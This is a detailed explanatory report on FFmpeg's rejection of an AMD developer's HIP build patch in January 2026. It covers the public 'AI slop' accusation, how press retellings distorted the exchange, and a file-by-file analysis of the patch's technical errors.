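# FFmpeg's accusation that AMD submitted unchecked AI-generated code

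## FFmpeg, AMD and how outside code is accepted

FFmpeg is an open-source toolkit for converting, playing and editing video and audio. In late January 2026, a developer at the chip maker AMD sent the project a patch (proposed changes to its source code) that would let FFmpeg use AMD's HIP software on Windows. An FFmpeg reviewer, Zhao Zilli, asked for a manual check of all AI-generated code before submission, and someone with access to FFmpeg's X account then publicly complained to AMD about its "AI slop". The AMD developer defended the code. According to PCGamesN's *AMD just got accused of using AI-generated code*, the project rejected the patch on technical grounds, because FFmpeg could already use AMD's graphics processors through a different system, Vulkan.

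### What FFmpeg does and who writes it

A video file usually holds compressed pictures and compressed sound. To convert one, FFmpeg separates the two, decodes them into uncompressed frames and sound samples, makes any changes the user wants, encodes the result in the new format and packs it into a new file. A filter is a component that makes one of these changes, such as resizing the picture. FFmpeg comes as command-line programs and as libraries that other programmers build into their own software.

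Most people who use FFmpeg probably do so only through other programs. PCGamesN lists Chrome, HandBrake, OBS Studio and VLC among the programs that use it. Jean-Baptiste Kempf, who works on VLC, writes in *FFmpeg 9.0* (2026) that most media players and conversion workflows rely on it. VLC itself relies heavily on two of FFmpeg's libraries. A fault that gets into FFmpeg can therefore affect many people who have never heard of it.

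FFmpeg has a small group of developers for such widely used software. Kempf counts more than 2,200 commits (changes accepted into the project's history) from over 160 authors in version 9.0, which came out in August 2026, four and a half months after the previous version. The work is also divided very unevenly. One developer, Niklas Haas, made more than 300 of those commits in a single library.

FFmpeg's contributors include volunteers, paid consultants and people who write for it as part of a job elsewhere. Press accounts tend to describe the project as volunteer work. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, for instance, contrasts the companies that profit from FFmpeg with the volunteers who must fix its security holes. As for the consultants, the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund for open-source infrastructure, gave FFmpeg money in 2024, and under FFmpeg's call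 for proposals (2025) each developer whose proposal succeeded would sign an agreement for the work. AMD's developer belonged to the third group, and it was not unusual for a chip maker's employee to submit a patch. FFmpeg's commit history for January 2023 contains work that an Intel employee signed, on filters that place several videos side by side using the graphics chip.

### From patch to commit

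For most of its history, FFmpeg took patches through a public mailing list, where anyone could read and reply to them. In July 2025 the project opened code.ffmpeg.org, a site that works much like GitHub. Contributors there submit patches as pull requests, and others comment on them before a maintainer (a developer who looks after part of the project) accepts or rejects them.

The mailing list stayed open too. Derek Buitenhuis (2025), replying to the announcement of the new site, called having both "basically the worst possible outcome", arguing that few people could follow two channels, so fewer would look at each patch and weaker code would get through. The manual for FFmpeg 8.0.1, *developer.texi*, which was current in January 2026, still directed contributors to the mailing list alone. FFmpeg added the new site to its *CONTRIBUTING.md* (2026), a short note for GitHub users, only on 22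 February. AMD's developer submitted the patch on the new site as pull request #21595 (2026), and a copy went to the mailing list.

According to the March 2026 text of FFmpeg's *Developer Documentation*, contributors should reduce a change to one self-contained piece before submitting it, and check that a smaller patch or simpler code could not do the same job. They should also explain what the change does and why, and run FATE, FFmpeg's collection of regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. New modules should come with tests or a reason for having none.

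The site then runs automatic tests. FFmpeg's draft announcement of code.ffmpeg.org (2025) promised them for every commit and pull request. The tests can catch code that fails to compile or changes a known result. Reviewers decide whether FFmpeg should include the feature and whether another developer will be able to understand the code in five years, because tests cannot settle those questions.

Anyone may review a patch. The author must address every comment, either by revising the patch or by arguing the point, and each new version goes through review again. A patch that draws no further comments counts as approved. According to FFmpeg's manual, a simple patch can pass at once, but a large one will generally need many rounds and can wait several weeks when reviewers are busy.

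The outside changes FFmpeg accepts range from small fixes to large sets of patches. A Tencent employee fixed a memory error in a filter that turns interlaced video into whole frames; the error appeared with videos only a few pixels high. The entry in FFmpeg's commit history gives a command that reproduces the error, its cause, the exact condition that fixes it and the reviewer's name. In 2024, AMD sent a large set of patches for its own video software, AMF. The AMF code entered FFmpeg in early 2025 with a description of what changed between six versions. The second version tidied the header files and the third removed an unnecessary class. Later versions improved error handling, fixed problems with HandBrake and fixed a memory leak. AMD had therefore recently taken code through a long FFmpeg review.

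When a patch has approval, somebody with write access commits it. People become maintainers by sending a patch that adds their name to a file, which the other maintainers review like any other patch. Under the manual, anyone who objects to a new maintainer should do so in public, under a full name, and be willing to take over the area instead. Refusing a patch is less formal, and it does not go in if the objections stand and no maintainer is willing to commit it.

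The version of FFmpeg's *Community* rules dated 17 January 2026, nine days before the AMD patch, sets out who settles disputes that review cannot. The General Assembly has the final say over the whole project. It consists of everyone who has written more than 20 patches in the previous 36 months, plus people whom the existing members vote in, and it elects two committees of five for one-year terms. The Technical Committee decides technical conflicts and can take up any other technical matter it sees fit. It normally has 96 hours to decide once it has the arguments, and its decisions bind all contributors. A decision stands for at least a year unless a majority of the Assembly reopens it. Members with a personal or financial interest in the outcome should stand aside, and some FFmpeg developers do work for the companies concerned. The committee does not steer the project, and nobody needs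 its permission to submit or refuse an ordinary patch. The Community Committee handles personal conflicts and enforces a code of conduct, which calls for respect towards outsiders as well as members.

PCGamesN describes the AMD patch as failing in ordinary review and mentions no committee.

### Why a chip maker sends code, and what the project takes on

A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip that runs many small calculations at once. This suits video because each frame contains many pixels, most of which need the same processing. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the Linux kernel. CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general programs on its GPUs, and FFmpeg already had several filters that used it. HIP (Heterogeneous-compute Interface for Portability) is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Vulkan is an open standard for using GPUs from any manufacturer, and FFmpeg's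 announcement of version 8.0 (2025) lists drawing, calculation and video decoding among Vulkan's uses. AMF (Advanced Media Framework) is AMD's own software for encoding, decoding and processing video.

A GPU feature is worth little to buyers until programs use it. If FFmpeg supports AMD's chips, the developers of HandBrake or OBS Studio can offer that support with much less work than if each had to deal with AMD's software separately. AMD gave a related reason for its AMF patches, writing that its GPUs and a separate video accelerator card would share one programming interface on Windows and Linux, which would make integration easier. AMD also has a competitor to match in Nvidia, whose CUDA platform FFmpeg already supports. AMD's developer presented the HIP patch as groundwork similar to that support, on which people could later build filters for AMD's GPUs.

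AMD could instead keep a modified copy of FFmpeg and update it whenever the original changed. FFmpeg discourages this at the start of its manual, where it calls maintaining outside changes "time-consuming and error-prone" and adds that code in the main project "will be maintained by FFmpeg developers". Contributing the code would therefore spare AMD this ongoing work, but FFmpeg's developers would have to do it.

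Some of that labour is routine work to keep each component running as compilers, drivers and FFmpeg's internals change. Maintaining GPU code also requires the right equipment. Anyone checking the HIP support would have needed a Windows machine, a fairly recent AMD GPU and AMD's development kit. Under the manual, the author of a change and the developer who commits it are both responsible for it and should try to fix any problems it causes. But an employer can move the author to other work, leaving the code to the remaining developers.

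Removing code later can also be slow. Once FFmpeg offers a function to outside programs through its libraries, it promises that programs using the function correctly will keep working until the next major version. To remove the function, developers must first mark it as obsolete, then wait for a major release to delete it. The HIP patch added build machinery and no public function, so the promise would not have applied to it directly, but it could well have applied to later work that used HIP. Reviewers have reason to ask who will maintain such a patch, even when the code is correct.

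FFmpeg does accept such commitments, from AMD among others. In 2024, reviewers asked AMD why it wanted AMF support when Vulkan was becoming available, as Phoronix reported in *AMD Aims For AMF Decode In FFmpeg, Questioned Over Vulkan Video Commitment*, but the AMF code still went in. The developer who sent the HIP patch also has a filter in FFmpeg's commit history that uses Microsoft's Direct3D 12 graphics system, dated 2 March 2026, about five weeks after the dispute. FFmpeg 9.1, released in November 2026, has a new filter for AMF's picture enhancement and several features that run only on Nvidia GPUs, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Megjelent az FFmpeg 9.1 „Gauss” verziója* (2026). The refusal in January concerned one patch and did not end AMD's work with the project.

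### "AI slop" and AI-written code in January 2026

"AI slop" is a dismissive name for AI output that somebody has passed on without enough human checking. People first used it mostly for pictures and text, and programmers later used it for code and bug reports. FFmpeg's developers had used the word against a large company before. In autumn 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for the video in a 1995 LucasArts game, and It's FOSS reported that the maintainers called the finding "CVE slop", after the catalogue numbers that security researchers give to software flaws. The maintainers objected that a very rich company was using AI to find faults in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. Their use of "slop" could therefore be a complaint about who was left to do the work, and did not necessarily mean that the AI's output was wrong.

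By January 2026, programmers commonly used LLMs (large language models, the kind of AI that writes text and code). Some accepted suggestions a line or two at a time as they typed. Others described a function to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, or gave a whole task to a coding agent, which could edit several files and run the tests before returning the result. In its report on the AMD dispute, PCGamesN called AI help with code "rapidly becoming standard practice" and saw nothing wrong with it as long as people checked that the output worked and suited its purpose. That was a journalist's judgement, given without figures, but Zhao's request rested on much the same view, since it called for manual review and not a ban on AI.

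The complaint against AMD therefore contained two claims, that AI had written the code and that nobody had checked it properly. Either could be true without the other. A developer can check an LLM's output thoroughly, line by line, and people were sending FFmpeg badly checked patches long before LLMs could write them.

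## What FFmpeg said and what AMD's developer answered

The review comment, the post on X and the developer's answer all came within four days at most. According to the date stamp in pull request #21595, AMD's developer finished the patch at 13:39 Eastern time on Monday, 26 January 2026. By 30 January, the games site FinalBoss had reported the refusal in *AMD Accused of Submitting Unreviewed AI-Style Code to FFmpeg* (2026). PCGamesN gives the fullest account of the exchange and is the source for all quotations from it below, but it does not date the individual steps.

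### The exchange

AMD's developer did not mention AI in the patch or its description. The reviewer, Zhao, brought it up: "please ensure a thorough manual review of all AI-generated code before submission." Zhao then called some of the code's comments "unnecessary" and pointed out programming techniques that PCGamesN summarizes as non-standard. Zhao ended the review by saying that AI-generated code "tends to be verbose" and needs "the developer's own judgment and cleanup".

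Someone using FFmpeg's X account posted a screenshot of Zhao's comment and wrote, "Hi @AMD. FFmpeg developer @quink_lamy is not happy with your AI slop patches."

AMD's developer did not accept the criticism. "From my practice, those steps […] are necessary," the developer wrote, in a sentence shortened by PCGamesN. The developer went on, "This is not related AI or human", and described the steps as "really my experience and my practices". The developer then explained why the extra comments had seemed necessary and offered to remove them. PCGamesN reports the post on X before this answer, but the answer may well have come first, since the developer was responding to the points in Zhao's review.

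FFmpeg eventually rejected the patch because the project already had Vulkan support. PCGamesN does not report anyone citing AI authorship as a reason, so going by its account, a handwritten patch could also have been rejected.

AMD itself appears to have made no public statement. PCGamesN asked the company for comment and had printed no reply by April 2026.

### Who was speaking for FFmpeg

PCGamesN spells the reviewer's name "Zhao Zilli", and the sites that followed it copied the spelling. The commit history of FFmpeg (2025) has the name as Zhao Zhili, for example in a November 2025 entry that adds support for encoding video on Rockchip chips. Zhao also goes by "quink", which fits the handle @quink_lamy, credited in the X post that showed Zhao's comment.

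Zhao, the reviewer, signed the November entry from an address at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. The exchange therefore seems to have been between employees of two large companies rather than between a volunteer and a corporation.

Zhao's comment reads like ordinary review. Zhao asked for something the developer could do, gave examples the developer could fix, and made no complaint about AMD as a company. But at least in the words PCGamesN quotes, Zhao assumed AI authorship without asking about it. Asking would have been easy and might have produced a clear answer.

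The post on X is much blunter than what Zhao wrote. The poster changed Zhao's "AI-generated code" to "AI slop" and described Zhao, who had asked for more careful checking, as "not happy". The post also mentions "patches", although PCGamesN describes only one. Readers needed the screenshot to learn what was wrong with the code. PCGamesN does not report whether Zhao agreed to the post or knew of it beforehand.

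PCGamesN attributes the January post only to a team member with access to the account. The most likely author is Kieran Kunhya, a video engineer and FFmpeg contributor. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for FFmpeg*, from a May 2026 interview with Kunhya and Jean-Baptiste Kempf, introduces Kunhya as "the man behind" the account. But he was not always the only person who could post, so his authorship is not established. After X changed how people could share an account, Kunhya (2023), in *X (Twitter) Access*, asked for access for himself and Derek Buitenhuis. A month later Buitenhuis (2023), in *Release 6.1*, confirmed that he had access and said he had written a few posts.

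### What the answer covers

Zhao's request to check the AI-generated code presupposes that AI wrote at least some of it and, because it came after the code had arrived, suggests that nobody had checked it well enough. Zhao's examples bear mostly on the checking, since a careful reader would cut a needless comment whoever had written it. They point to AI authorship only if one accepts Zhao's general view that AI-written code is wordy. The X post uses the phrase "AI slop", which presents both disputed claims as settled.

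The meaning of the developer's answer depends on what "those steps" were, and PCGamesN cut the quotation where the developer might have specified them. The patch's description contains five numbered steps for building FFmpeg with HIP on Windows, from installing a set of Unix-style tools to running the final build commands. A new 91-line text file contains much the same instructions. The developer probably meant these steps, or comments and explanations of the same kind. PCGamesN also takes the answer as a defence of the patch's extra comments and explanations.

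Read this way, the answer is mainly about whether the code was checked. A developer who has followed a set of instructions, found them necessary and decided to keep them has given them some thought, which partly answers the charge that nobody checked the code. But this applies only to the passages the developer was defending, not to the rest of the 745 lines. PCGamesN also reports no reply to Zhao's criticism of the programming techniques.

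The developer's answer is much less clear about authorship. "This is not related AI or human" could mean that AI had no part in the steps, or that it doesn't matter whether AI or a person wrote them because a user needs them either way. The second reading seems closer to the words, since the developer dismisses "AI" and "human" together. The claim to personal experience doesn't settle the question, because someone who knows from long practice how to build a program on Windows can still have an LLM write up the instructions. The developer's English is not idiomatic, so the grammar is weak evidence for either reading.

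It seems unlikely that the developer denied using AI and PCGamesN left that out, because a plain denial would have been the most newsworthy sentence in the exchange.

Several retellings nevertheless report a denial. Open Source For You's *FFmpeg Enforces Human Review Standards, Pushes Back On AMD's AI-Style Patch* says the developer denied using AI, and cites as evidence the same quotation with the same cut. FinalBoss says the developer explained that the steps "were not the result of AI". Neither quotes anything from the developer that PCGamesN doesn't, and both repeat the misspelling of Zhao's name. They appear to be rewrites of PCGamesN's article, so their agreement with each other should count for very little.

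Other details changed in the same way. PCGamesN says only that AI-written code in general should ideally be well optimised, but Open Source For You lists "weak optimisation" among the faults that FFmpeg's maintainers found in AMD's patch. An anonymous blog post, *amd tried to slop up ffmpeg and got flattened* (2026), calls the optimisation "genuinely garbage". The blogger also misquotes the end of Zhao's request, changing "before submission" to "before wasting our time", and credits the X post to quink_lamy, the developer whom that post describes as unhappy. PCGamesN tried to reach AMD, which seems to have turned into a report that AMD had "reached out to clarify". Together, these versions make the reviewer ruder and the denial firmer than PCGamesN reported.

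The developer argued the point but also offered to remove the comments. This is normal in FFmpeg code review, so the offer is not an admission.

Before the dispute, FFmpeg had accepted the same developer's code for region-of-interest encoding, a technique that spends more of a video's data on chosen parts of the picture, such as faces. The developer's Direct3D 12 filter, which turns interlaced video into whole frames, followed in March 2026, after the dispute. Given this record, the developer probably had some idea of what FFmpeg expects of a patch. The record is poor evidence on whether an LLM helped with the HIP patch, because experienced programmers use LLMs too.

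### The case for and against complaining in public

FFmpeg's post on X named AMD and not the developer, but a single person had sent the patch, and anyone could identify them from the pull request. The complaint was therefore bound to expose an employee to criticism, and an employee would ordinarily not be free to argue with strangers on a company's behalf. The anonymous blogger ridiculed the developer's answer and joked about the humiliation of an AMD "intern". The effect of FFmpeg's post on the developer is hard to reconcile with the project's own code of conduct.

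There is still a reasonable case for addressing the company. The patch was for AMD's software and chips, and AMD stood to gain from it. If AMD's staff were sending out code that nobody had read properly, only AMD could change how they checked it. Raising the matter only with the developer would have treated a possible failure of the company's procedures as one person's carelessness.

Kempf and Kunhya defend this style of complaint on the Lex Fridman Podcast, though they are discussing companies other than AMD. Kempf says that because projects like VLC are so small, blaming companies on social networks is "the only very strong power we have". For more than a year, a fault in Google's app store kept the VLC team from updating the player on Android. They got an answer only after they publicly threatened to stop distributing it there, where it had around 100 million users. Kempf also says he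 has no point of contact at Microsoft, even though he counts VLC among the ten most used programs on Windows.

Kempf and Kunhya tell a similar story about Microsoft Teams, whose staff marked a problem as high priority on FFmpeg's public bug tracker. FFmpeg asked for a long-term support contract, and Microsoft offered a single payment of a few thousand dollars. Kempf says the manager they dealt with had hardly any experience of open-source projects, and he thinks large companies often fail to explain to their staff how such projects work. Kunhya adds that the account's posts have raised awareness of FFmpeg and increased donations substantially, but not by enough to pay one full-time developer.

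These points do not fit the AMD patch very well, though they are fair and the Android case in particular is hard to argue with. An AMD developer had sent code and was answering review comments on it, so the company was not ignoring FFmpeg. FFmpeg also had people to write to at AMD, since the two sides had worked through six versions of the company's AMF code only about a year earlier. AMD's developer had already had code accepted into FFmpeg, whereas the Teams manager apparently did not know how open-source projects work.

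It is unclear whether FFmpeg posted before or after the developer answered, but either order does little to justify the post. If the post came first, FFmpeg complained publicly without waiting for a reply. If it came afterwards, the developer had already offered to remove the comments that Zhao objected to. In both cases ordinary review was working, and the refusal that followed did not depend on publicity.

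Kunhya also defends the posts by saying that nobody should take them too seriously. He compares the arguments on X to a rap battle and to professional wrestling, in which people trade insults without personal ill will. That comparison may be fair when the other party is a company's official account or someone with their own following, but it is less convincing for an employee who had joined a code review and had not chosen to take part in a public contest. Kunhya and Kempf concede that one of the account's earlier quarrels went too far, and Kempf says he phoned the other person to calm things down.

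FFmpeg's developers did not all agree with how the account was run. In October 2025, three months before the AMD post, they were voting on whether to remove the access of those who ran the project's social media. One developer who voted to let them keep it conceded that their approach might be confrontational, but thought this was how a project got noticed.

Kempf says elsewhere in the interview that FFmpeg cares whether code is good, not who contributed it or which large company employs them. Zhao's review comes close to that standard, since most of it was about the code, while the post on X was about whose code it was. The post might have been defensible as a complaint about AMD's procedures if FFmpeg had shown a pattern of unchecked patches from the company. The plural "patches" hints at such a pattern, but the screenshot showed one comment, and PCGamesN reports no other case. The post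 presented a reviewer's suspicion about a single patch as a fact.

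## The patch, file by file, and its errors

FFmpeg's site emailed the full text of pull request #21595 to the project's developers when AMD's developer opened it. The emailed text is the first version, so it lacks any corrections the developer made during the review. The patch adds 745 lines across six files and removes three lines, all of which it adds back in longer form.

| File | Lines added | Purpose |
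|---|---|---|
| `compat/hip/dynlink_loader.h` | 307 | Opens AMD's HIP library while FFmpeg is running |
| `compat/hip/hip_runtime.h` | 187 | Supplies the basic definitions that HIP code needs |
| `configure` | 76 | Adds HIP options and a test of the compiler |
| `doc/build_with_hip_sdk.txt` | 91 | Explains how to build FFmpeg with HIP on Windows |
| `doc/general_contents.texi` | 63 | Adds a section on HIP to FFmpeg's general documentation |
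| `ffbuild/common.mak` | 21 | Adds rules for turning HIP source code into part of FFmpeg |

The two header files (`.h`) make up about two thirds of the new lines, and the two documents about a fifth. The changes to the configure script and build rules, which connect HIP to the rest of FFmpeg, total fewer than 100 lines.

### What each file is for

A header file declares functions and data types that other source files can use. The loader header contains code that opens AMD's HIP library (`amdhip64.dll` on Windows) while FFmpeg is running and looks up 24 functions by name. If FFmpeg depended on the library directly, it would not start on a computer without it. With the loader, such a computer could still run everything except the HIP filters. GStreamer, another open-source toolkit for video and audio, uses the same technique. *hip: Remove build-time SDK dependency* introduced it there so that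 people could build GStreamer without AMD's development kit.

The second header is modelled on FFmpeg's *Minimum CUDA compatibility definitions header* (2019). FFmpeg's developers wrote the CUDA header so people could compile CUDA filters without Nvidia's proprietary kit. According to the commit message, it covers only the basic functions the project's filters use. The CUDA header had 131 lines in an early version and later grew to 192.

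The HIP header starts at 187 lines, and no filters use it yet. It repeats many of the CUDA header's definitions almost line for line, such as those for pairs and groups of four numbers, and a comment near the top acknowledges that it is based on that header. The copyright line credits "FFmpeg contributors" for 2024 to 2026 but leaves out the developer who wrote the CUDA header. The HIP header also goes beyond the CUDA header, with eight atomic operations instead of one. These operations let many threads safely change the same number.

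People run the configure script before they compile FFmpeg. It checks which compilers and libraries the computer has and records which features to build. The patch adds two ways of compiling HIP code. The option `--enable-hip` selects hipcc, AMD's compiler command, and without that option the script tries Clang, a general open-source compiler. In both cases the script tests the compiler on a GPU kernel called `hello` that does nothing.

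FFmpeg's first support for compiling CUDA code was much smaller. It added 75 lines in five files in a May 2017 commit based on work by an Nvidia employee. The comparison is a little unfair because FFmpeg added its CUDA header and other parts later, while AMD's developer sent everything at once. But FFmpeg's manual asks contributors to reduce a change to one self-contained piece. AMD's developer could have sent the new build rules first and left the loader until a filter needed it.

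### From a .hip file to a working filter

HIP code can be compiled in two ways, according to AMD's *HIP compilers*. A program can carry its GPU kernels as text and compile them when it runs, or a developer can compile them in advance. The patch uses the second method. Suppose that somebody wrote a filter for resizing pictures and put its GPU kernel in a file called `scale.hip`. The new rules would handle it as follows:

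1. The HIP compiler would turn `scale.hip` into `scale.hsaco`. A `.hsaco` file contains a code object, AMD's term for compiled GPU kernels.
2. A small FFmpeg tool called bin2c would write out the bytes of that file as a long list of numbers in a C source file, `scale.hsaco.c`.
3. The ordinary C compiler would compile the list, and the linker, which joins compiled files into one program or library, would put it into FFmpeg's filter library.
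4. When a user ran the filter, its code would open AMD's library through the loader and pass it the stored bytes. It would then find the GPU kernel by name and start it for each frame.

FFmpeg's CUDA filters work in nearly the same way, except that the compiler produces PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's driver translates into instructions for whichever Nvidia GPU the computer has. A `.hsaco` file already contains the final instructions for a particular AMD chip. Several of the errors below look like CUDA habits that do not work for AMD.

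The patch provides rules for the first three steps and a loader for the fourth, but it contains no `.hip` file and no filter. Even if FFmpeg had accepted it, users could not have processed any frames with HIP. A mistake in the GPU code or the loader could also go unnoticed until somebody wrote the first filter.

### The loader that cannot compile

The clearest error is in the largest file. The loader header gives each function a type, which tells the compiler what the function accepts and returns. It names the type for `hipInit` like this:

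```c
typedef hipError_t (*hip_init_fn)(unsigned int flags);
```

Further down, a macro looks up each function. A macro is a shorthand that the compiler expands into longer code before compiling. This one begins:

```c
#define LOAD_FUNC(name) \
    ctx->name = (name##_fn)HIP_GET_PROC(ctx->lib, #name);
```

The `##` joins two pieces of text, so `LOAD_FUNC(hipInit)` refers to a type called `hipInit_fn`. That type does not exist, because the header names it `hip_init_fn`. All 24 functions have the same problem. Any source file that included the header would fail to compile, even if it never used the loader, because the faulty code is in the header.

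No file in the patch includes the header, so FFmpeg would still build. The developer could easily fix the error by renaming the types or writing the macro differently. The error matters mainly because it shows that nobody can have compiled a program that includes this header as AMD's developer submitted it. The developer may have had a working loader earlier, but in that case somebody changed the names afterwards and did not test the result.

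The same file has a second weakness, which would be harder to notice than a compile error. One of HIP's functions fills in a description of the GPU, including its name and memory size. The calling program must first set aside space for this description, and the header defines how much. According to a comment at the end of that definition, newer versions of HIP may add fields. If a newer library used a longer description under the same function name, it would write past the end of the space and could corrupt other data.

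### Problems the first filter would probably have met

The other header also appears to have several errors. These are less certain than the mismatched names, and a test on a Windows computer with an AMD GPU would confirm them or rule them out.

A GPU kernel runs as many copies at once, called threads, each of which processes part of the picture. HIP programmers identify that part using built-in values such as `threadIdx`, the thread's position within its group. The patch defines these values using functions from AMD's device library whose names begin with `__ockl`. Clang's *HIP Support* explains that GPU code relies on that library and on HIP's header files. But the patch also passes hipcc the options `-nogpuinc` and `-nogpulib`, which exclude the header files and the library, respectively.

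A GPU kernel that used `threadIdx` would therefore probably fail to link, because nothing would supply the function that `threadIdx` relies on. Nearly every useful GPU kernel needs a value like `threadIdx`. The configure script would not detect the problem, because its test kernel is empty.

There is also a discrepancy over one of these functions, `__ockl_get_local_size`, which the patch uses to find how many threads are in a group. LLVM's *target_impl.hip*, older code for AMD's GPUs from the compiler project that includes Clang, has this declaration:

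```c
EXTERN uint64_t __ockl_get_local_size(uint32_t);
```

In that version, the caller supplies the index of a dimension (width, height or depth) and gets one number back. The patch instead declares a function that takes no input and returns three numbers. The linker does not compare inputs and outputs for functions of this kind, so a mismatch could give wrong values without an error message.

The patch also marks GPU kernels in an unusual way. A programmer writes `__global__` before a function to show that it is a GPU kernel. FFmpeg's CUDA header and *__clang_hip_runtime_wrapper.h*, the LLVM header that Clang uses for HIP, both define `__global__` as an attribute called `global`. The patch defines it as `amdgpu_kernel` instead. That attribute exists, but without `global` the compiler may treat the function as ordinary code for the main processor and leave it out of the GPU file.

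For reading pixels, the CUDA header has a function called `tex2D`, with the instructions that fetch a value from a picture. The HIP header only announces the function:

```c
template<typename T>
inline __device__ T tex2D(hipTextureObject_t texObject, float x, float y);
```

The line ends before any instructions, so it implements nothing, although a comment above it describes a "simplified version for basic texture operations". The CUDA header contains only what FFmpeg's filters use, so anyone converting those filters to HIP would probably have needed `tex2D` early on.

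The alternative route, through Clang, seems to have a more basic fault. The patch runs Clang with the option `-S`, which makes it stop at assembly, a readable text form of machine instructions. This works for CUDA because PTX is text that Nvidia's driver can read. But AMD's assembly must be converted into binary code before a GPU can run it, according to AMD's documentation. Clang would probably have written assembly text to a file ending in `.hsaco`, which HIP could not have loaded.

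### A default for the wrong chip

Both the patch's description and its documents require an AMD GPU with "RDNA2 architecture or newer". RDNA2 is the chip design in cards such as the Radeon RX 6800. Unless the user chooses otherwise, however, the configure script compiles for a different chip:

```sh
hipccflags_default="--offload-arch=gfx900 -O2"
```

The option `--offload-arch` sets which chip the compiler produces code for. According to the patch's list of chips, `gfx900` means the Radeon Vega 56 and Vega 64, which came before RDNA. The RX 6800 is `gfx1030`. The default, `gfx900`, therefore targets cards that the stated requirements exclude instead of the required ones.

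This matters because AMD's GPUs do not all run the same instructions. AMD explains that in most of these chip names, the first part of the number gives the main family, the next an update within that family and the last a smaller variation. Vega is in family 9, RDNA2 in family 10 and RDNA3 in family 11. A newer family may process instructions in a fundamentally different way. Developers can often recompile their source code for a newer chip with few changes, but AMD does not guarantee compatibility across families.

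One difference is the number of threads that carry out the same instruction together. AMD's *include/ck/utility/get_id.hpp Source File*, part of a library of GPU code, sets this number to 64 for family 9 and 32 for other chips. RDNA chips can also work in groups of 64, and AMD's *ROCm compiler reference* gives an option for choosing between the two sizes. But the size has to be set when the code is compiled.

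Smaller mismatches can matter too. Some chips have optional features that a developer can turn on or off when compiling, and the code has to match the setting on the device. If it doesn't, the program may run slowly or give incorrect results, according to LLVM's *User Guide for AMDGPU Backend*. HIP would more likely refuse to load code built for an entirely different GPU family. The patch's loader lists an error code, `hipErrorNoBinaryForGpu`, for GPUs without suitable code.

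An RX 6800 owner who followed the five build steps exactly might see the build finish normally, but a HIP filter installed later would not work. A careful user could avoid the problem, because the developer included a note directly below the build commands on how to choose another chip. The developer also states there that the default is `gfx900`, but does not explain that this is the wrong choice for every card the patch is supposed to support.

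Defaulting to a single chip has precedent. IREE, a compiler for machine-learning programs, uses `gfx908` when its user does not name an AMD chip. In early 2025, FFmpeg's configure script also named one old Nvidia chip generation as its default for CUDA, which was reasonable because Nvidia's driver can translate PTX for newer chips. Copying that approach for AMD would explain the choice of an old chip quite well, but nothing in the patch confirms that this happened.

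The developer had better options. AMD's compiler accepts `--offload-arch` several times, so one build could have covered both RDNA2 and RDNA3. LLVM's developers have also worked on "generic" targets, which let one compiled file run on several related chips, but without some features. Tye (2024), reviewing *Introduce GFX9/10.1/10.3/11 Generic Targets (PR #76955)*, asked for documentation that these targets have versions. GFX9, the family that includes Vega, has a separate generic target from RDNA2, so generic code for Vega would not have solved the problem.

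Compiling the GPU kernels when the program runs might have suited FFmpeg best. AMD recommends this, despite some loss of speed, for software that has to work on many GPUs unknown to its developer. FFmpeg fits that description. GStreamer's code can compile kernels either at runtime or in advance. *hip: Add support for AMD kerenl precompile*, which added the second option, left the chip name blank by default.

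### Instructions that disagree

The text file and the patch's description give this command for preparing a build:

```sh
./configure --enable-hip --enable-nonfree
```

The new section in FFmpeg's general documentation gives only `./configure --enable-hip`, which would fail. FFmpeg's configure script keeps a list of components whose licences the project treats as non-free, and it stops with an error if a user enables one without `--enable-nonfree`. The patch itself adds `hip` to that list.

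The missing option also has legal consequences. According to the script's help text, a build with `--enable-nonfree` is "unredistributable", so HandBrake or OBS Studio could not have shipped FFmpeg built this way. Compiling with Clang avoids the restriction, as it does for CUDA, but in this patch it seems to produce assembly text instead of a usable file, so the patch as submitted probably gave other projects no way to distribute a working HIP filter.

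The two documents also differ on which tools to install. The text file requires MSYS2, a set of Unix-style tools for Windows, and explains how to get a compiler through it. The general documentation requires Visual Studio 2019 or 2022, Microsoft's programming software, and leaves out MSYS2. Both setups might work, but a reader couldn't tell from either document. The general documentation also requires RDNA2 or newer but lists two Vega chips as supported a few paragraphs later.

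The general documentation also describes Clang's role incorrectly, stating that FFmpeg detects Clang automatically if hipcc is not available. In the configure script, the choice depends on whether the user asked for `--enable-hip`. If the user did and hipcc does not work, the script stops with an error without trying Clang. If the user did not, the script tries Clang even if hipcc is available.

### Settings with no effect

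Two smaller errors would have done little harm. In the first, the build rules offer a choice between storing GPU code in compressed and uncompressed form:

```make
ifdef CONFIG_HSACO_COMPRESSION
```

The instructions after this line apply only if the setting exists, and the patch never creates it, so FFmpeg would always have used the uncompressed form. That form works but takes more space. For CUDA, FFmpeg's configure script turned a similar setting on or off depending on whether the computer had the compression tools.

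Creating the missing setting would not have been enough, because FFmpeg must also unpack compressed code before passing it to the GPU. *avfilter: compress CUDA PTX code if possible*, the commit that added compression for CUDA, included a 96-line helper file for loading the code, and AMD's patch has no equivalent. With the setting on, a later HIP filter might have received compressed data that it could not read.

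The other harmless error is in the help text of the configure script. The patch adds this line:

```text
--hipcc=HIPCC  use AMD HIP compiler HIPCC or clang [\$hipcc_default]
```

Square brackets normally contain the default value. In this part of the script, the shell replaces a name that follows a dollar sign with its value, unless there is a backslash before the dollar sign. Users would therefore have seen the literal text `$hipcc_default`. The line for the compiler's options has the same mistake, while the neighbouring lines for CUDA have no backslash. Even without the backslashes, the brackets might have been empty, because the patch sets these defaults after the script has read the user's options.

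The configure script also contains a setting that nothing uses. It gives `HIPCC_C` the value `-c`, then clears it in one line when HIP is on and in another when HIP is off. The CUDA code that the patch imitates has a reason for a similar arrangement, because it clears its setting in only one of the two cases. Here the developer could have set an empty value once. The extra lines don't affect the result, but a reviewer has to read all three to work that out.

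### The same instructions three times

The build instructions appear in the patch's description, in the text file and, in a different form, in the general documentation. The description also serves as the commit message, which FFmpeg would have kept permanently in its history. Of the text file's 63 non-blank lines, 29 repeat that message word for word, including the link to AMD's development kit, the command for installing tools and the list of required files.

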